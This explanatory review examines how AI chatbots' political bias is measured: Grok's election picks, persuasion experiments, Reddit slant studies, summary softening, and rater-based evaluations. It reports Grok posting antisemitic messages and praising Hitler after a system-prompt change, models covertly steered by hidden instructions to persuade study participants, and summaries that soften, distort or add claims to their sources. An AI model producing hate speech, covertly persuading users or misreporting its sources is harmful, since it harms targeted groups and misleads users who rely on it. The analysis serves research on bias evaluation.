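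The direction of Grok's answers can also depend heavily on the set-up. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races and told them to name one candidate. Grok chose Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers and GPT chose Democrats in 97 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. Convovo used the developers' interface, but the consumer versions of both chatbots declined to choose when asked the same question directly.

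Grok's preference for Republicans disappeared when Convovo turned off web search in a sample of 30 races. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that Grok made no choice in 27 races and picked Democrats in the other three. GPT still picked Democrats in 24. Convovo's founder, Tapan Parikh, suggests that Grok's choices came largely from its searches and sources, which often included conservative voter guides. Every Grok request also included about 1,240 tokens (pieces of text) that the interface added and the researchers could not read or remove.

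Results for one release may not hold for the next. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 in February and Grok 4.3 in July with scripted conversations about abortion. When the user claimed to be strongly liberal, Grok 3 took a position in 56 per cent of its third replies, and those replies averaged 9.2 on the study's stance scale. Grok 4.3 took a position in 30 per cent, and those replies averaged 3.9. The averages come from only 28 and 15 replies, but the gap between them is large.

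### The posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, the day before xAI released Grok 4, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic messages. It called itself "MechaHitler" and linked a Jewish surname to "anti-white" hatred. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the supposed problem, it named Adolf Hitler. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) also reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. Grok's text replies stopped that afternoon, and xAI deleted many of the posts.

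A few days earlier, xAI had added a line to Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions that guide its replies) telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed the line on the day of the posts.

In its apology, xAI blamed a software update that was active for 16 hours and called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" (The Hill, *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*). In a fuller statement, quoted by Willison (2025), xAI blamed three instructions to Grok: not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said these instructions led Grok to reinforce users' leanings, including hate speech in the same thread.

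Musk gave a different account in a post that Maginative reproduces. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the underlying model. The two explanations are compatible if the model had learned antisemitic material in training and the instructions made it more likely to appear, but in that case the cause was not independent of the model.

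A test of Grok's political lean could not have predicted the posts, partly because these tests consist of questions about policies such as taxes and abortion. They don't prompt a model to comment on a stranger's surname or give it a thread of hostile messages to imitate. The posts also expressed hatred of a group and praise for mass murder, which have no fixed place on a scale built from views about taxes and guns.

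Even if a test did trigger such an answer, the average score would barely change. If one of Promptfoo's 2,500 replies had praised Hitler and scored 0, Grok's average of 0.655 would have fallen by less than 0.0003. A left-leaning average does not contradict media reports about the posts, although Promptfoo presents its results as a correction to them. Promptfoo also tested Grok 4, not the earlier version that wrote the posts.

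The New York Times measured Grok's lean during these weeks by asking it questions from an ideology survey under successive versions of xAI's instructions. According to FlowingData, more than half of the answers had moved right by 11 July, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues. Grok's average would have understated how much its answers changed, and neither shift would have helped anyone predict what it posted on X.

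### Steered and unsteered conversations

The instructions a company gives its model can also change how the model affects people. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,523 Americans. Each participant considered four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For most of the proposals, they talked with a chatbot for three minutes before saying whether they were in favor or opposed.

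The researchers chose models that had scored as especially conservative or liberal on each topic. On gun control, for example, the conservative group included Grok 4.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and the liberal group included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to argue for its assigned side. In others, they told the same models only to stay on topic and behave naturally. For comparison, some participants talked to a chatbot that presented both sides, and others had no conversation.

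Steered models moved opinions in both directions. Unsteered models had an estimated effect of −0.2 percentage points, and the effect of steered models was 10.6 points larger. The odds ratio for unsteered models was 0.98, where 1 means no effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.17. The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest meaningful effect was an odds ratio of about 1.56, so the experiment rules out an effect of that size for unsteered models but not a small one.

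Across all conversations, opinions moved 3.5 points towards the models' measured positions. The steered conversations account for this shift, so it does not show that a chatbot's ordinary political lean persuades its users.

The unsteered models may have had no effect because their answers expressed little of the positions they were chosen for. The researchers had measured those positions by telling the models to answer as voters, but in the experiment the models explained a proposal as assistants. A model that answers against an assault-weapons ban as a voter may give a balanced summary of it as an assistant. The experiment therefore can't show whether one-sided answers like those Grok gave in the Post's test would persuade people when the model hasn't been told to persuade them.

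The participants also gave their opinions immediately after a single conversation, and the effect may fade or build up with repeated use. They could only support or oppose each proposal, so the experiment measured how many people changed sides, not whether anyone's views moved further from the centre.

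## Calm wording and distant positions in written text

A model's written answers are closer to ordinary use than its forced choices, but they are harder to score. In a survey, the model picks a position that someone else has already worded, whereas a reader of free text has to infer the position. A scoring method can also respond to the text's tone, its choice of arguments, or how strongly the view is stated.

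### Four sentences about rent

The invented sentences below all propose left-wing housing policies. They differ in how far the policy goes and in how angry the wording is.

| | Calm | Heated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild position | The city should limit rent increases to 5 per cent a year. | Greedy landlords are bleeding families dry, and the city must stop them raising rents by more than 5 per cent a year! |
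| Radical position | The state should take over every rented home and pay the owners nothing. | Landlords are parasites, and the state must seize every rented home without paying them a penny! |

The takeover is radical only if most of a named population rejects it, which a poll could check. A method that measures extremity has to separate the rows of the table. A method that detects insults would separate the columns instead, and one that labels each text left or right would give all four sentences the same label.

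Tone and position can be hard to separate. "Parasites" adds only hostility. "Every" and "nothing" can also look like emphasis, but they are part of the proposal, since buying some rented homes at the market price is a different policy. Deleting all the strong words would therefore change both the tone and the position.

A passage can lean politically without proposing anything, for example by giving three arguments for a state takeover of rented homes and none against it. A sentence can also mention a radical position without adopting it, as in "Some tenants want the state to take over every rented home." A chatbot that explains a debate writes many such sentences, and a grader who confuses mentioning a position with adopting it will attribute other people's positions to the model.

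### Partisan vocabulary on Reddit

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied comments on r/politics, the largest political forum on the website Reddit. They report that after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, while both groups became less hostile.

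They compared the three months before the release with the three months after it, then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier:

effect = (after − before in 2022–23) − (after − before in 2021–22)

The subtraction removes seasonal changes that repeat every year. The data cover 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors, and the analysis compares each author with themselves at other times.

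The slant score runs from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) and depends on phrases that one party used more than the other in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" lowers a comment's score and "gas prices" raises it. The hostility score measures how close a comment's words are to "hate" in a numerical model of word meanings. A third score, toxicity, estimates the share of readers who would call the comment toxic.

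The slant score measures how partisan the vocabulary is, not how extreme a proposal is. The calm sentence about taking over every rented home could easily score 0, because members of Congress rarely discuss such a policy. Quoting an opponent's slogan counts as much as endorsing it. Wang and colleagues checked the score against seven automatic classifiers and found positive but modest correlations. The strongest in their published figures was about 0.03, which is almost no relation.

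The estimated effects are −0.0030 for liberal authors and +0.0026 for conservative ones, on a scale two points wide. Wang and colleagues note that a shift of this size would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30 per cent of its group. This is possible because at least half of all comments score exactly 0 and many others score close to it, so a tiny shift moves a comment past many others.

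The comparison year is a bigger problem. The published coefficients are enough to work out each group's average slant in all four periods, relative to autumn 2021:

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| September–November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| December 2022–February 2023 (after ChatGPT) | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

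Neither group's slant changed much after the release, and the conservative authors moved very slightly left. Nearly all of the reported polarisation comes from the previous winter, when both groups moved towards the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a departure from the earlier year's pattern rather than an absolute divergence between the groups.

The movement in the earlier year is probably regression to the mean. The researchers classified people as liberal or conservative from their comments between June and November 2021, which includes the whole period covered by the first row of the table. Someone who happened to write "gun violence" a few times that autumn would count as liberal, and their later comments would tend to drift back towards 0 whatever they believed. Most of this drift was over by autumn 2022, so subtracting the earlier year's movement makes it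 look as if people polarised when their scores stayed flat.

Other results in the study fit this explanation. The effect is largest among authors with the most extreme initial scores, and about four times as large among infrequent commenters, whose initial scores rest on fewer comments. Wang and colleagues attribute the second pattern to heavier use of language models. They also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released a year earlier. This should have shown almost no effect, but it showed one about as large as that of the real release, in the opposite direction. They take this as evidence that the forum was not already polarising, but it also suggests that something was wrong with the comparison year.

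The finding on civility is more reliable because nobody sorted the authors by hostility. Hostility scores fell by about 0.004 in the winter of the release, a very small drop given their standard deviation of 0.12, and hardly changed in the winter before. Toxicity fell by about 0.002 relative to the earlier year, equivalent to two fewer readers in a thousand calling a comment toxic.

It is less clear that language models caused the drop, because hostility also fell in comments that the researchers classified as human. The researchers suggest that polite machine-written comments changed the forum's norms, but another event that winter could also have affected human comments.

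The researchers had no record of who used ChatGPT and relied partly on a detector that OpenAI published in 2019. The detector gave the median comment only a 16.5 per cent chance of being human, although three of the four periods in the study came before ChatGPT existed. This weakens their proposed explanation that replies written with a language model echo the politics of the post above them. A reply that repeats a post's phrases will get a similar slant score even if it disagrees with the post. Comments the detector labelled as machine-written were also longer, which gave them more room for repetition.

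A before-and-after comparison like this can show that the writing on a forum changed around the time of ChatGPT's release, though here even the change in slant is doubtful. Wang and colleagues point out that such a comparison can't show that the writers' beliefs changed. It also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of everything else that happened in those months.

### When a summary softens its source

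Models can also make a strongly worded source read like a mild one. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested how GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash report the positions of political parties. They took the positions from two official websites that helped voters compare parties before the 2025 elections in Germany and the Netherlands. Each model received a passage about a party's view on one policy and was asked to say briefly where the party stood. Three other language models then judged the answers using a list of yes-or-no questions.

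The models almost never praised or criticised a party, and they averaged 98 per cent on the five questions about impartiality. They did worst on the question about whether they softened the intensity of the party's language. Each judge found softening in 9 to 17 per cent of answers. In the German test, GPT-5.4 softened the most. The language of the right-wing AfD lost the most intensity and that of the centre-left SPD the least. Peters and colleagues suggest that models pull political language towards a neutral register, so the language of parties furthest from that register changes the most.

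The party's name seems to matter as well as its language. When the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Party A", GPT-5.4 softened less, and the result for the AfD improved more than any other party's. But the judges also saw the party's name in the question, so they may have expected stronger language from the AfD and noticed its absence more often.

The uneven softening varied with language and country. Asking for answers in English considerably narrowed the gaps between German parties. In the Dutch test, it appeared only when the models answered in English, and was half as strong. The best evidence for it therefore comes from GPT-5.4 writing in German about German parties.

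A model can soften a party's language without changing the position it reports. The models did very well on a separate question about whether the answer captured the party's stance and main content, provided the passage was clear. They mostly reported what a party wanted, but with less force. A reader who takes forceful language as a sign of a radical position might still place the party too close to the centre, though Peters and colleagues did not test readers.

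Tone and position are hard to separate because some intense words are part of the policy. To check how intense their passages were, the researchers counted German words meaning "immediately", "never" and "any" along with words like "scandalous". A summary that leaves out "scandalous" changes the tone, but a demand to close a power station "immediately" may become a different demand without that word.

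Gemini 3 Flash had also rewritten all the parties' passages to a standard length, which more than doubled the share of intensifying words in both countries. For example, the Dutch Socialist Party wrote in three short sentences that demonstrating is a basic right, that everyone may attend, and that the police may not arbitrarily record who is there. In the rewritten version, the right is inalienable and the party "fiercely" resists surveillance. A model could therefore have failed the test for leaving out "fiercely", a word the party never used.

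Peters and colleagues found almost no relation between how much rewriting had lengthened a passage and whether the judges saw softening in the answer. The rewriting therefore probably doesn't explain the differences between parties, but the overall amount of softening is uncertain. The judges disagreed more about softening than about any other question on impartiality, and no humans checked their verdicts.

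Summaries can also change how committed a source sounds. In another part of the test, Gemini rewrote the passages so that nobody could tell whether the party supported the policy. In the German test, only 61 per cent of the models' answers mentioned that the party's position was unclear, and about a quarter of the answers added claims that the passage did not contain. When the researchers supplied two contradictory passages about the same German party, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often reported the first without mentioning the conflict. A model can therefore make a radical party sound milder and an evasive party sound more definite.

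### What evaluators ask raters to judge

Evaluators can compare a summary with its source. They need another standard when a model writes its own answer to a political question, and two prominent evaluations used very different ones.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts. They cover 100 topics, each in five versions that range from an emotionally charged liberal question to an equally charged conservative one. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. It looked for five faults:

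- dismissing the user's political view
- escalating it with language that amplifies the user's stance
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Most of the bias appeared in answers to charged prompts, especially liberal ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show any political bias, but this figure includes conversations that have nothing to do with politics.

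These scores have no sign, so they don't show which side a model favours, and none of the five faults is about distance from a centre. If someone asks a neutral question about high rents, and one model recommends the 5 per cent limit while another recommends the takeover, both have given their own opinion and covered only one side. OpenAI's published definitions contain no instruction to give the takeover a worse score.

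Escalation is the concept closest to extremity, but it is measured against the user's own position. If a user supports a rent limit and the model responds by demanding a takeover of rental housing, the model has taken a more extreme position than the user. The same answer might not count as escalation if the user had already called for the takeover.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest.

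In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a later round covering models released by late summer 2025. Grok came out as the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left lean. Promptfoo, by contrast, had placed Grok to the right of both GPT-4.1 and Gemini.

Raters in Hall's study said whether an answer was slanted and, if so, in which direction, and the researchers averaged their replies. The average shows the direction of the slant, which OpenAI's score does not. But the size of the average can reflect how many raters noticed a slant rather than how far the position was from a centre. Suppose left counts as −1, no slant as 0 and right as +1. If all 100 raters see the rent limit as left-leaning, it scores −1. If 80 see the takeover as left-leaning and 20 see no slant in its calm wording, it scores −0.8, so the milder policy looks further left.

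In one real answer, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued that the United States should abolish the death penalty and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. Raters saw the answer as left-leaning, which is reasonable because it took a side and left out opposing arguments. But American states are divided over the death penalty, so abolition is well within ordinary politics there.

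The wording of an answer may also affect how slanted it seems. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often, and raters saw less slant in them. These answers also tended to present arguments from both sides, so the experiment can't show how much of the reduction in perceived slant came from the wording.

Hall objects to AI companies grading themselves, and reports that language models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Anthropic's published tests of Claude Opus 4.5, which he praises as thoughtful, cover even-handedness, willingness to present opposing perspectives, and refusals. These tests are useful, but a model could be even-handed between two positions that are both far from the public's median.

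Neither OpenAI's evaluation nor the survey directly measures distance from a centre. Sabin-Miller and colleagues came closer by having people use a slider to rate how far left or right a statement was. To do the same for a model's essay, a researcher could restate each proposal in plain words and record whether the essay endorses it. Raters would then place the plain version on a scale of concrete policies, and the researcher would compare that placement with the median answer of a named population. Because raters would see only the plain version, a word such as "parasites" in the essay could not influence them.

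### Labels at the ends of the scale

Most researchers could not afford to have people rate thousands of passages this way, so they would probably use language models as graders, which may place too many texts near the middle. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models to read the headline and opening paragraph of about 1,000 news articles and place each article on a scale from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). The models gave the expected label to 19.2 per cent of "Far Left" articles and 2.0 per cent of "Far Right" ones.

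The gap is large, but it is based on only three far-left articles and 28 far-right ones. Each of the 26 models labelled every article, and they were correct 15 times out of 78 on the far-left articles and 15 times out of 728 on the far-right ones. Three articles are too few to show that models recognise the far left better.

The average errors are more informative. An article at the end of the scale can be misplaced only towards the centre, so the average error of 1.88 for far-right articles means the models put them at about +1.1 on average, close to "Lean Right". They put the far-left articles at about −1.7, between "Lean Left" and "Left". Across all articles, the models' placements averaged 0.26 points too far left. A constant shift of that size would explain nearly all of the difference in error between the two ends. Without it, both groups would be about 1.6 points too close to the centre.

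Some of these errors may come from the labels rather than the models. The labels came from Ground News, which rates whole publications and gives every article its publisher's label. A far-right website's plain report about a storm would be labelled "Far Right", and a model that correctly called it centrist would be marked wrong. The test therefore can't measure how often models fail to recognise articles that argue for a far-right position.

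A grader that avoids the ends of its scale would be poor at identifying radical positions. It could score a proposal to take over every rented home as an ordinary left-wing policy. A study that relied on such scores could then wrongly report that a model's radical writing was moderate.
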